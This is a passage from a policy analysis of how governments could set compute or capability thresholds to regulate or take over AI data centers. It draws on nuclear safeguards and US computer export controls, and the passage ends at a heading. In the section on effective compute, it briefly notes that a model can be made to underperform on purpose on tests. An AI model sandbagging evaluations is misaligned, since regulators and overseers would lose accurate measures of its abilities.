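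The IAEA replied in September 1994 to an earlier version of the report. Its deputy director general, Bruno Pellaud, wrote that the agency had repeatedly reviewed the values, considering the physics, the cost of inspections and the availability of weapons technology, and had found too little reason to change them each time. He added that inspectors had some chance of detecting a diversion of any size, including one below the significant quantity.

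IAEA spokesman David Kyd was blunter with *The Wall Street Journal*. He said the agency had known for some time that its figures were too high, but that its member states set them. Lower figures could easily double the $68 million a year the agency spent on inspections.

Carson Mark, who had led weapons design at Los Alamos, defended the old values on other grounds. He said that expert designers could make a bomb with less material, but that it wasn't clear terrorists could. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the US government, suggested a middle value of 4 kg of plutonium or somewhat less.

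Cochran and Paine seem to have been right about the physics, since the IAEA's own spokesman conceded the point, but the rule did not change, and Cochran found the same values still in use in 2005. A fixed number can outlast the science behind it when correcting it costs money and the governments that would pay also make the decision. A state that wanted to lower an AI cutoff would meet the same resistance, because every reduction adds sites to inspect.

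### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Everyone in that dispute accepted that a bomb needs some minimum amount of material. The official figure was 8 kg, and the lowest estimate for a one-kiloton plutonium bomb was 1 kg, assuming a highly skilled designer. At Ho's best guess of 10× a year, the training compute needed for a given capability falls eightfold in about 11 months, and it can keep falling after that.

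There may well be a comparable floor for training compute, but no one knows where it is, so a regulator can't set a cutoff just below it and leave it unchanged.

Plutonium also can't be copied. If someone steals a kilogram, the factory is a kilogram short, and IAEA inspectors look for such shortages. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. Nuclear laws could fall back on controlling the material when plants became smaller and easier to hide, but controlling weights would be a much weaker fallback for an AI law.

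### An export limit that rose almost a thousandfold

The second precedent, US export controls on computers, is closer to a cluster-size cutoff because the controls were based on computing capacity, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The government required a licence to export powerful computers to certain countries because such computers help engineers design weapons.

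GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) describes the system that the Clinton administration introduced in January 1996. (GAO, then the General Accounting Office, audits the government for Congress.) The system sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to the first tier, which included Western Europe and Japan, needed no licence, while sales to the fourth, which included Iran and Libya, were practically banned. China and Russia were in the third tier, and the table shows how the limit for that tier changed.

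| Date | Limit for unlicensed sales to third-tier countries | Computers available at the time |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones | Analysts expected 7,000 MTOPS to be widely available by 1997 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers | Clusters of ordinary parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS, up from 85,000 | One of ten companies named by the government sold a machine in this range |
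| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure | Some Chinese clusters of ordinary parts ranked among the world's fastest computers |

The limit for civilian buyers rose 27-fold in the six years to January 2002, or about 1.7× a year. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found seven revisions and a nearly thousandfold increase since 1993.

A limit fixed at 7,000 MTOPS would soon have required officials to license sales of office computers. Most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006).

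Some numbers stayed fixed because people forgot about them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) mentions a 500 MTOPS figure in a clause about processing licence applications. The government finalised that figure in 1996 and then "repeatedly overlooked" it while raising the main limit. One anti-terrorism control still used 6 MTOPS, about the speed of Intel's 386 chip from the 1980s.

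### Controllability

The reasoning behind the 1996 limits came from a Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense Departments. Its main idea was controllability. Below some level of performance, computers are so common that the government can't track them at a cost it is willing to bear, so a limit set there can't be enforced.

According to GAO, the study listed six things that affect this level: a computer's power, its physical size, how easily its owner can upgrade it, how many units the maker sells, whether it sells them directly or through resellers, and what the cheapest version costs. The study assumed that a model became uncontrollable after two years on open sale, as buyers replaced old machines and makers lost track of them. It concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable.

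The study also found that many US national security programs used computers rated at about 7,000 MTOPS, or at 10,000 and above. A useful limit had to be high enough to enforce but low enough to keep such computers from the countries it targeted. No limit could do both if ordinary computers became fast enough for the same work.

GAO accepted that computers were spreading but found no data behind the study's numbers. The study never calculated the cost of control, and it put the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult at between 200 and several thousand. GAO's own research suggested that third-tier countries couldn't readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. In later testimony, GAO complained that the terms "widely available" and "uncontrollable" were not clearly defined and did not appear in any law or regulation. Controllability is a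 sensible idea, but officials applied it here by treating a guess about the market as a fact.

GAO's more serious criticism was that nobody had checked what foreign governments could do with the newly unlicensed machines. The Energy Department finished a study of nuclear uses in June 1998, two and a half years after the change. It found that personal computers were good enough to design a simple first weapon. After their nuclear tests that May, India and Pakistan might also make better use of machines of only 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS.

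Those machines were well below the civilian limit. The limit rose with the market, but the computing needed for this work did not. Raising the limit kept the rule enforceable but gave up part of its purpose. An AI cutoff that only rises would do worse, because the compute needed for a given capability is falling.

### How Congress slowed the increases

In a defence law that Clinton signed on November 18, 1997, Congress required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. If the Defense, Energy or State Department objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. To raise the threshold, the president had to report to Congress on foreign availability, possible military uses and the effect on national security, then wait before the change could take effect.

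The administration warned that the notices could cause a "bureaucratic logjam", according to the Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*. But a Commerce official's testimony implied about two notices a week. The notices also helped the government catch some doubtful sales. It asked for a full licence application in more than 10% of cases, according to a U.S. House of Representatives hearing.

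The next increase came in July 1999, three and a half years after the previous one, as GAO noted. The law can't explain the whole gap, because nearly two of those years had passed before it existed, but it did delay later changes. When Clinton raised the licensing limit for third-tier countries to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, the change took effect at once, but the matching change to the notification level did not take effect until February 2001. The waiting period was 180 days when a U.S. Senate hearing discussed shortening it, and was down to 60 days by 2006.

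The limit rose almost sevenfold between August 2000 and January 2002 despite the delays, and the required reports did little to check the increases. To justify raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS, President George W. Bush's administration predicted that machines of that speed would be widely available in early 2002, and it named ten manufacturers. GAO contacted them and found that by May only Unisys was making one. Defense officials had taken the forecast from industry representatives, and the Commerce Department had made no formal study of foreign availability.

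Current AI laws that let officials update a threshold face the same risk, because the companies they regulate often have the best information.

### Replacing the measure

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that government and industry experts considered MTOPS, the unit used to set the limit, an "outdated and invalid" basis for licensing. The rule covered individual machines, so a buyer could get past the limit by clustering machines that didn't need a license. An AI developer could similarly avoid a cluster-size cutoff by using several smaller sites.

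Officials disagreed about how much clusters mattered. Staff at Los Alamos said clusters were harder to run than to build. In an October 2001 analysis, the Defense Department concluded that clusters didn't match stand-alone machines, while the State Department thought clusters had made effective control impossible.

The government had been considering other measures since 1999. One was simply to count processors, and another added the speed of memory or of the links between processors. All of them were hard to define or needed even more confidential data from manufacturers. In April 2006 it adopted adjusted peak performance:

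adjusted peak performance = sum over all processors of (weight × peak speed in 64-bit arithmetic)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and 0.3 for other processors. The limit of 0.75 weighted teraflops therefore allowed about 2.5 trillion operations per second on other processors but only 0.83 trillion on vector processors. The old formula also counted operations on shorter numbers, which overstated some machines' scientific computing power by up to a factor of two. AI regulators have a similar problem with chips that run much faster in 8-bit formats.

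The Bureau of Industry and Security said the new formula targeted a "controllable class" of expensive, specially ordered machines and released more common ones from control. The United States proposed the limit in April 2005 to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate export controls. The group agreed in December, the president reported to Congress in February 2006, and the rule took effect on April 24. Even with broad support, the change took a year, and it came more than five years after GAO reported that the old measure was invalid. By Ho's best guess, the compute needed for a given AI capability would fall tenfold over that year and more than 100,000-fold over the longer period.

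Large AI sites are easier to control than exported computers were. A data center stays where its owner built it, and only 25 sites were above 100,000 H100-equivalents in June 2026, far fewer than the 200 units at which tracking might become difficult, according to the Stanford study. A state could probably enforce a cutoff at 100,000 H100-equivalents, but it would still have to decide what to do about smaller clusters that can train the same models. Export officials dealt with the equivalent problem by removing controls on ordinary computers. A state that wants to keep a particular capability out of private hands can't do that without giving up its aim.

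## Can a cutoff be indexed so that it keeps its meaning?

A law can make its cutoff move by a stated rule, much as some pensions rise with prices, but the rule depends on what the state wants to hold constant. A cutoff meant to keep a particular capability inside covered sites must fall as training becomes more efficient, while one meant to cover only the leading sites must rise as those sites grow.

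The EU's AI Act mixes the two aims. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and Article 51(3) requires the European Commission to amend that number when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". Heim and Koessler point out that the Act defines the risky models by comparison with the most advanced ones, which suggests that the number should rise with the frontier. But Article 51(3) also lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to change the number, and a regulator who wants to track a fixed capability would lower it in response. More efficient hardware, the article's other example, lets more developers afford to train a model with 10^25 FLOP but doesn't change what that model can do. The Commission can raise or lower the number, and the Act doesn't specify which.

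### A cutoff that falls as efficiency improves

If training efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a cutoff that tracks a fixed capability follows a simple rule:

cutoff after t years = starting cutoff / g^t

The table starts from 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s, in 2026. It assumes that the longest practical training run stays the same length.

| Year | Cutoff in H100s if g = 3 | Cutoff in H100s if g = 10 |
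|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 2027 | 33,000 | 10,000 |
| 2028 | 11,000 | 1,000 |
| 2029 | 3,700 | 100 |
| 2030 | 1,200 | 10 |

At the slower rate, the 2030 cutoff equals about four racks of Nvidia's newest chips. They would cost around $43 million at Colossus's price per chip, and perhaps $9 million by 2030 if chips keep getting cheaper at the recent pace. At the faster rate, a cluster of two ordinary servers with eight H100s each would exceed the cutoff. A policy that began by covering a few dozen giant sites would have the state owning computer rooms in universities, hospitals and mid-sized companies.

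The state would also have to find these data centers. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) judge that data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 are probably also fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. A cutoff that falls 3× a year gets close to 1,000 chips by 2030, while one that falls 10× a year reaches 1,000 by 2028 and 100 by 2029.

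Heim and Koessler add that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast the cutoff needs to fall. If hospitals and software companies get better at withstanding attacks, for instance, a model with the same abilities does less harm, and the state can lower the cutoff more slowly or leave it alone. This qualification is sensible, but a government would need separate evidence for each danger it had in mind that defences had improved.

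### Why some proposals also limit research

A government that expects this problem can give someone the power to keep lowering the limit. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), for example, proposes an international agency that could reduce its cap on computation to compensate for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think lowering the limit won't be enough.

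Their draft agreement, which the United States and China would lead, aims to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans. Its limits are far below the general ones in Executive Order 14110:

| Activity | Limit | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any training run | 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
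| Keeping chips together or networked | 16 H100-equivalents | Must be in a declared, monitored facility |

The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. At 50% use in an 8-bit format, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could therefore do a small run but would find a banned one impractical. The agreement doesn't require state ownership, so large data centers could stay in private hands under inspection. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger site and use them remotely.

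Scher and colleagues assume that efficiency improves 3× a year, so the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored shrinks 3× a year. Starting from 16 H100s, it would fall to a single H100 in about two and a half years. That would take 14 months at 10× a year, and one year at 16×, the median in Aaron Scher's separate work on catch-up progress. Ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

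The ban on large training runs would weaken just as quickly. Training DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If efficiency improves 3× a year, a developer could match R1 with a legal run of 10^24 FLOP by about April 2026. If it improves 10× a year, a developer could already have done so in August 2025, three months before the proposal came out. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they consider dangerous partly to leave room for such gains.

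For these reasons the agreement also bans research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or that would undermine monitoring. A single discovery can also deliver years of progress at once, as the Transformer did, and governments might get little warning. A method unlike today's might need far less computing. To enforce the ban, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Scher and colleagues believe only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP could use only methods on an approved list.

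Barnett, a co-author of the agreement, reaches the same conclusion in the August 2026 paper on how governments could lose control of AI. Given published estimates of the efficiency gain from 3× to 60× a year, Barnett thinks holding AI back for more than a few months would probably require some limits on research.

If those limits worked, the state would hardly need an index. If they cut the yearly gain from 3× to 1.2×, a fixed cutoff with a tenfold margin would hold for more than 12 years instead of about two. But nobody has shown that a research ban could reduce the gain by that much. A state acting alone couldn't stop foreign laboratories from publishing better methods, and Barnett warns that limits on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems can do the research. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. A government that only wanted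 to own some data centers would be taking on a much larger intervention to keep its cutoff meaningful.

### A cutoff tied to the largest sites

The other kind of index sets the cutoff at a fraction f of the largest site's capacity. If f is 0.1, private developers can own sites with up to a tenth of that capacity.

Suppose compute at the frontier grows by a factor of h each year and everyone has the same methods. After t years, the largest exempt cluster has f × h^t times the compute the leader had at the start, and each operation achieves g^t times as much. The exempt developer catches up with the leader's starting position when f × h^t × g^t = 1, which gives:

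lag in years = ln(1/f) / (ln g + ln h)

With f = 0.1, g = 3 and h = 4, the lag is about 11 months. Lowering f to 0.01 doubles it to 22 months.

The next table uses the same formula to compare other cutoffs, for a capability that first appears at ten times the compute available to the largest exempt cluster. For a cutoff fixed in dollars, h is 1.49, the yearly growth in performance per dollar.

| What the cutoff holds constant | Lag if g = 3 | Lag if g = 10 |
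|---|---|---|
| Capability (cutoff falls by g each year) | No catch-up | No catch-up |
| Computing capacity | 25 months | 12 months |
| Cost in dollars | 18 months | 10 months |
| A tenth of the frontier, with h = 4 | 11 months | 7 months |

The frontier-relative cutoff is the worst at keeping an existing capability out of private hands. It is worse even than a fixed cutoff, because exempt developers gain from both better methods and the larger clusters that the rule allows them each year.

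That allowance has grown quickly. In September 2024 the largest site had 100,000 H100s, so a cutoff at a tenth of the record would have been 10,000. By late November 2026, with Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, the cutoff would have been 147,500. A private company could then have owned a cluster bigger than the largest in 2024. If training efficiency improved 3× a year, a cluster at the cutoff could do about 16 times as much useful training as the 2024 record holder could at the time.

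The rule keeps the leader's advantage at a factor of ten in effective compute, but it keeps the delay constant only while g and h stay the same. If progress speeds up, the same factor of ten corresponds to a shorter delay. A government that needs a year to prepare its defences would have to lower f whenever progress accelerated.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count general-purpose systems as frontier AI if their performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. Defining the frontier by time avoids having to convert a ratio into months, but a regulator can't apply the definition to a building before anyone has trained a model there. Brundage and colleagues accept that measures such as computing power or spending are easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

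### How many models each kind of line would catch

A frontier-relative line does keep the regulator's workload steady. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning compare fixed and frontier-relative thresholds on training compute. They project the world's supply of AI computing, estimate how much of it will go into training, and divide the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

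The number of models above a fixed threshold keeps rising, with forecasts for the end of 2028 of 103 to 306 models over 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 over 10^26 (90% intervals). If the threshold were instead a tenth of the largest training run to date, the median forecast stays at 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, though the uncertainty is wide, from about 6 to 35 a year.

Past data show a similar contrast. Between 2020 and 2023, the number of notable models above 10^23 FLOP rose from 2 to 54. The number released each year within a factor of ten of the largest run was 7, 19, 16 and 11. The second count depends much more on how developers divide the available computing than on how much there is. It could change if the state took over the largest sites and ran fewer, bigger projects on them.

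The forecast probably undercounts smaller models, because it uses a database that includes only notable ones. It also counts models rather than sites. One company may release several large models a year from the same cluster, and a large site may never train one, so the number of sites can't be inferred from the 14 to 16 models. Even so, the stability matters for a licensing agency with a fixed staff, and even more for a state that has to pay for each site it takes.

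### Counting money instead of computing

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Critics objected that this would cover more and more models as computing got cheaper. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a later amendment added a second condition in response, a training cost of at least $100 million.

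A cost test indexes the FLOP limit upward without an official having to update it, because the same sum buys more operations as chips get cheaper. A facility cutoff of $3.5 billion would exempt clusters of up to 100,000 H100s at Colossus's prices, and clusters with nearly five times that capacity four years later. This spares small companies, but it makes catching up easier than a fixed number of operations would, as the comparison of lags shows.

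Ball and Ramakrishnan would rely less on tests based on models and focus regulation on the companies that develop them. Ball had argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are ineffective. In the paper's sample wording, a law would apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect the $1 billion cutoff to need far fewer updates because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their models do.

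One example is OpenAI's o1-mini, which SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered, although it was better at coding and mathematics than many larger models. A spending test would cover OpenAI regardless of the size of each model. It would also avoid arguments about how to count training compute, such as whether to include failed runs or the work of generating synthetic data. That ambiguity gives companies a reason to stay just under a compute cutoff and regulators a reason to audit them.

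A company-spending test suits a government that wants to supervise the leading developers. It does little to cover followers, since a developer with the 1,200-H100 cluster from the 2030 example would spend far less than $1 billion. It also identifies a company, not a site. That may be enough for a licence, but many developers rent their computing, so a state that wanted to own facilities would still need a rule for choosing which ones.

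### Letting officials change the number

Most existing rules set a fixed number and give officials some part in changing it, instead of tying it to a formula. Executive Order 14110 set provisional numbers and required the Commerce Department to update them regularly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* records that the department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024, four months before President Trump revoked the order.

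California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets its cutoff at 10^26 operations. The state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can make them. In the EU, the Commission can change the cutoff without a new law. Neither California nor the EU has set a date by which the number must change.

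The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. It also covered models distilled from such a model if their own compute cost exceeded $5 million. That clause addresses one of the main ways a small developer can catch up, without lowering the general limit.

The main difficulty with official revision is speed. Heim and Koessler recommend checking at least every couple of months whether a threshold needs to change. If g is 10, efficiency improves by nearly 50% in two months, which a regulator could cope with. But a check is useful only if a decision follows quickly, and changing the US export limit on computers took a year even with broad support.

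Scher and colleagues try to solve this with an emergency power. The head of their proposed technical body could change the limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. This could work for a limit on training runs, because a developer can stop a run and restart it later. It would be harder to apply to ownership, because a government can't sensibly take over a data center for 30 days and then return it because another country vetoed the new limit.

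Officials also have reasons both to lower a compute threshold and to raise it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that only two models exceeded 10^23 FLOP in 2017, compared with more than 200 by the time of writing. Lowering a threshold to that level would burden both developers and regulators. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold, but they also let more start-ups and universities reach any given capability, which Heim and Koessler describe as an argument for raising it. If a law requires only that officials keep the threshold up to date, they must decide which reason matters more.

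### Who would measure efficiency?

An index that tracks capability needs a yearly estimate of g, and small errors compound. If the state assumes 3× a year and the true rate is 10×, the cutoff is about 120 times too high after four years. If the state makes the opposite mistake, the cutoff is about 120 times too low and covers clusters it doesn't need to. Across Barnett's published range of 3× to 60×, the highest and lowest cutoffs after four years differ by a factor of 160,000.

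Measuring again each year would stop old errors from accumulating, but a single year of data is very noisy. The 2025 work that put AI tests on one scale found rates of 10× and 300× a year for two overlapping bands of capability. An index based on such figures could cut the legal size of a private cluster more than tenfold if one efficient model happened to come out in December.

The frontier-relative index is much less sensitive to this problem. To apply it, officials need only the capacity of the largest site, which they can estimate from permits and satellite images. They need g only to predict how long the lag will be. With f = 0.1 and h = 4, the lag is 11 months if g is 3 and five months if g is 60. This roughly twofold difference is still a large uncertainty for anyone planning defences, but it is far smaller than a factor of 160,000.

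A regulator could try to define the capability index in terms of effective compute, which combines the number of operations used with the quality of the methods. Heim and Koessler advise against this for now. Researchers don't agree on which test should define equal performance, or whether to measure before or after post-training. The result also depends on how the tester prompts the model. Developers can choose tests that favor their models or make a model underperform on purpose, and outsiders may need access to trade secrets to check the result. Heim and Koessler think effective compute is more useful inside companies, which have the data and can use the measure to decide when a model needs new safety tests.

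The companies with the best information about g would also have a stake in the estimate. Developers with exempt clusters would want the state to believe that progress is slow, so that the cutoff stays high. Owners of sites already covered might prefer a high estimate, which would bring their smaller competitors under the same rule. Manufacturers had a similar conflict of interest when US officials relied on their forecasts to raise the export limit.

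As a partial answer, Scher and colleagues propose requiring developers to hand over their training code and data for inspection before any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and allowing the technical body to test the finished model. Officials would then see efficiency gains in runs well below the banned size and could adjust the limits. The same approach could work for a cluster-size cutoff, but the state would have to inspect many private clusters that it neither owned nor licensed, which would remove most of the benefit of regulating only the largest sites.

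A state that already owned the largest sites could instead have its engineers try each year to reach the same reference level of capability with as little compute as possible. This would show how little compute the state's own methods need, but it would miss anything a private laboratory had discovered and kept secret.

### Planning around a moving line

Companies buy chips to use for several years, so a falling cutoff affects purchases long before it reaches a given cluster. A cluster built at half the maximum legal size would exceed the cutoff in less than eight months if the cutoff fell 3× a year, and in less than four months if it fell 10× a year.

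A company that wants to keep a cluster private for four years has to size it for the cutoff that will apply at the end. In the 2026 example, that cutoff is about 1,200 H100s if g is 3, even though the law allows 100,000 at purchase. A lender who thinks g might be 10 would finance only ten H100s. The official 2026 cutoff would mean little, because few investors would pay for a cluster that the state was likely to take before it had earned back its cost.

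The state could promise to leave existing clusters alone until their chips wear out. That would protect investors but leave private developers with the clusters that the lower cutoff was supposed to cover. Or the state could buy those clusters. Scher and colleagues note that the US government could take chips for public use under the Fifth Amendment if it compensated the owners. Because the cutoff would fall every year, the state would have to pay for another, larger group of sites each time.

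A published schedule would be easier to plan around. It could, for instance, divide the cutoff by three each year for five years, regardless of measured progress. Lenders could price the risk, but the cutoff would no longer track capability if actual progress differed from the schedule.

A frontier-relative cutoff is better for existing owners, because an exempt cluster stays exempt as long as the record cluster size keeps rising. Kumar and Manning describe a version in which the regulator fixes the reference model for three months at a time, and a facility rule could do the same with the largest site. Companies that want to expand would face the uncertainty. If the record stays near Colossus 2's level until the second half of 2027, as Epoch AI expects, the cutoff would barely move for months and then jump.

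Indexing the cutoff to the largest site creates a different problem for state ownership. At recent growth rates, a site that sets the size record is only a tenth as large as the new record holder in just under two years. The state would then own a site that its own rule leaves to the private sector, and would have to decide whether to sell it. Once the state owns every site above the cutoff, it also owns the largest site in the country, so its decisions about how much to build determine how large its private competitors may become. Investors would have to forecast public budgets as well as the pace of AI research.

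## Can tests of capability decide which facilities are covered?

Fixed and indexed cutoffs both use the size of a site as a proxy for what a developer can make there. A capability-based trigger depends instead on the abilities of a model, which are what the state is worried about. But those abilities belong to the model, not to the facility that trained it. A data center that finishes training a dangerous model can switch to weather forecasting the next day, and by then the model may be stored on a server in another country.

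The case for trying capability tests anyway grew stronger in December 2026. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and often far less. California's SB 53 starts to apply at 10^26 FLOP. A run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would take a cluster of 10,000 H100s about 87 days at 40% utilization, so a developer with Anthropic's methods could train a very strong model on less than a hundredth of Colossus 2's capacity.

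### Getting from a model to a building

A state could wait until someone has trained a model that crosses a capability threshold, and then cover the facility where it was trained. The evidence is best at this point because testers can examine the finished model. But by then the weights already exist, and taking over the facility doesn't recover any copies. The state would gain control over the next model trained there, if the developer doesn't move.

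It may also be unclear which site to cover, because a developer can pre-train a model in one place, do the reinforcement learning in another and generate training data in a third. DeepSeek trained Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model further on outputs from its own model. One pass of that training would have taken about half an hour on 1,000 H100s, on top of Alibaba's far larger run. A rule covering only the site of the final run would apply to the cluster DeepSeek used, while one covering every contributing site would also apply to Alibaba's, even though no model trained there had passed the capability threshold.

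Testing also requires the state to know that a model exists, which it may not if a company keeps the model for its own use instead of selling it. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's December charts included three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model scored well above Anthropic's strongest released model. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) argues that internal use often comes before release, involves the most capable versions and is among the least regulated parts of the industry. Anthropic published its charts voluntarily, but a firm with 1,000 chips in a warehouse has no reason to do the same.

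The second option is to act on a forecast before the training run. A developer trains several small models, fits a scaling law to their losses and extrapolates to predict the loss of the planned run. The developer then has to predict what a model with that loss will be able to do, which is harder.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of predicting how well AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) will score on tests. Some methods predict the score directly from training compute or release date. Others first predict a general measure of ability, such as a rating based on people's comparisons of models, and then use that to predict the score. The paper backtests the methods by using older data to forecast results that are already known.

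A forecast based on release date can't help a regulator choose between buildings, because it is the same for all of them. A forecast based on compute can distinguish a large site from a small one, but only for a specified training method. A regulator with the developer's plans and results from small training runs can judge a particular run, but one that knows only the building's capacity has to assume a general rate of efficiency progress. The forecast is then equivalent to the falling index, with the same uncertainty about g.

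A developer could also file an honest forecast and then use a better method, so a forecast suits a permit for one run better than a decision about a building that will host hundreds of runs.

The remaining option is to cover every facility of a developer whose models have crossed the capability threshold. Mehta proposes a similar approach, borrowed from banking, in which a regulator would designate certain laboratories as systemically important and scale their obligations to all their operations instead of to any single model. With designation, the regulator doesn't have to determine which site produced a model. Designation also covers the developer's next training run before it starts, and models the developer never releases.

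The rule misses newcomers, because the state will not yet have designated a developer when it trains its first dangerous model. Cheaper training makes this case more common. Many developers also rent their computing, so the facilities they use belong to a cloud company with thousands of other customers. If a designated company does own its sites, the rule would also cover buildings used only to answer users' questions.

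Banking also suggests that such designations may not be stable. Mehta notes that US regulators tightened their rules for designating financial firms in 2023 and proposed a partial reversal in 2026.

Under any of these options, the state must learn that a cluster exists, through chip sales, power use or informants, before it can ask what anyone has trained there. Capability tests therefore can't fully replace size as a first filter.

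### The lines companies have drawn for themselves

Several developers already have triggers of this kind in their frontier safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that the companies name in advance the abilities they would find intolerable without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use a biological weapon. They then test for signs of those abilities. In one kind of test, novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without it, and the testers measure how much the model raises the success rate.

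In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to turn these company thresholds into common ones that an outsider could audit. The paper quotes the companies' thresholds for cyberattacks in full, and they differ widely.

| Company and level | What crosses the line | What the line depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Harm, compared with a world without generative AI |
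| OpenAI, "High" (April 2025) | Automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finding and exploiting useful software flaws | Ability |
| OpenAI, "Critical" (April 2025) | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carrying out new kinds of attack from a broad instruction | Ability |
| Anthropic (February 2026) | No line; an earlier version put off the decision, and this one dropped the category | – |

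The same model could meet OpenAI's "High" threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's, for example if it can automate attacks but its developer lets only a few trusted customers use it. A law that required each company to follow its own framework would cover one company's sites and exempt another's even though their models had the same ability.

Anterola and colleagues propose expected harm as the common unit. For each type of attack, they multiply three numbers:

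expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They calculate this with and without the AI model, take the difference, and add up the differences across types of attack. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at one kind of attack, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If a model doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 5%, the expected harm rises to $100 million, so the model adds $80 million.

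The chance that a multi-stage attack succeeds is the product of the chances of success at each stage. If an attack has five stages, about a third of attempts succeed when each stage works 80% of the time, and more than three-quarters succeed when each works 95% of the time. A small improvement in a model can therefore more than double the harm, which makes it hard to set a capability threshold with a comfortable margin below it.

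The last step is to multiply the added harm by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 if anyone can use the model through a public online service, lower if only vetted customers can, and possibly higher than 1 if the developer publishes the weights, because users can then strip out the safeguards. With a factor of 0.1, the $80 million in the example falls to $8 million.

This makes sense for deciding who should get access. If it also decided which facilities to cover, a site's status could change because the company changed its customer list, even though the chips and weights inside stayed the same. Mehta's measure, which multiplies effective compute by a model's autonomy and reach, has a similar problem. A powerful model in complete isolation would score almost zero, so Mehta sets a minimum for reach once a model passes a capability threshold. A facility rule would need a similar minimum, because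 a thief or a new owner can quickly undo isolation.

The bigger weakness is the values Anterola and colleagues use for attempts, success rates and exposure, which they say are their own illustrative guesses. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk partly by damage of more than $1 billion. That is 0.2% of the central estimate, far too small to detect in the total, although SB 53 counts damage from a single incident rather than a whole year. The best public evidence on ability comes from a test in which an AI agent has to complete a 32-step attack on a practice network, which only roughly resembles a real one.

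Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to propose any number, so the method has least to offer there. A state would probably also want it most for biological weapons, because Pilz, Heim and Brown were least hopeful about defences in biology.

They treat AI research by AI differently, because it doesn't lead to one particular kind of harm. A regulator would measure the pace of AI progress, establish its normal trend and check whether a new model breaks it. They think this threshold would already cover the wording that all three companies use. METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before is the sort of evidence the regulator would need. But a break in the trend can be traced only to a company or an industry, not to a particular facility.

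### Perplexity as a common yardstick

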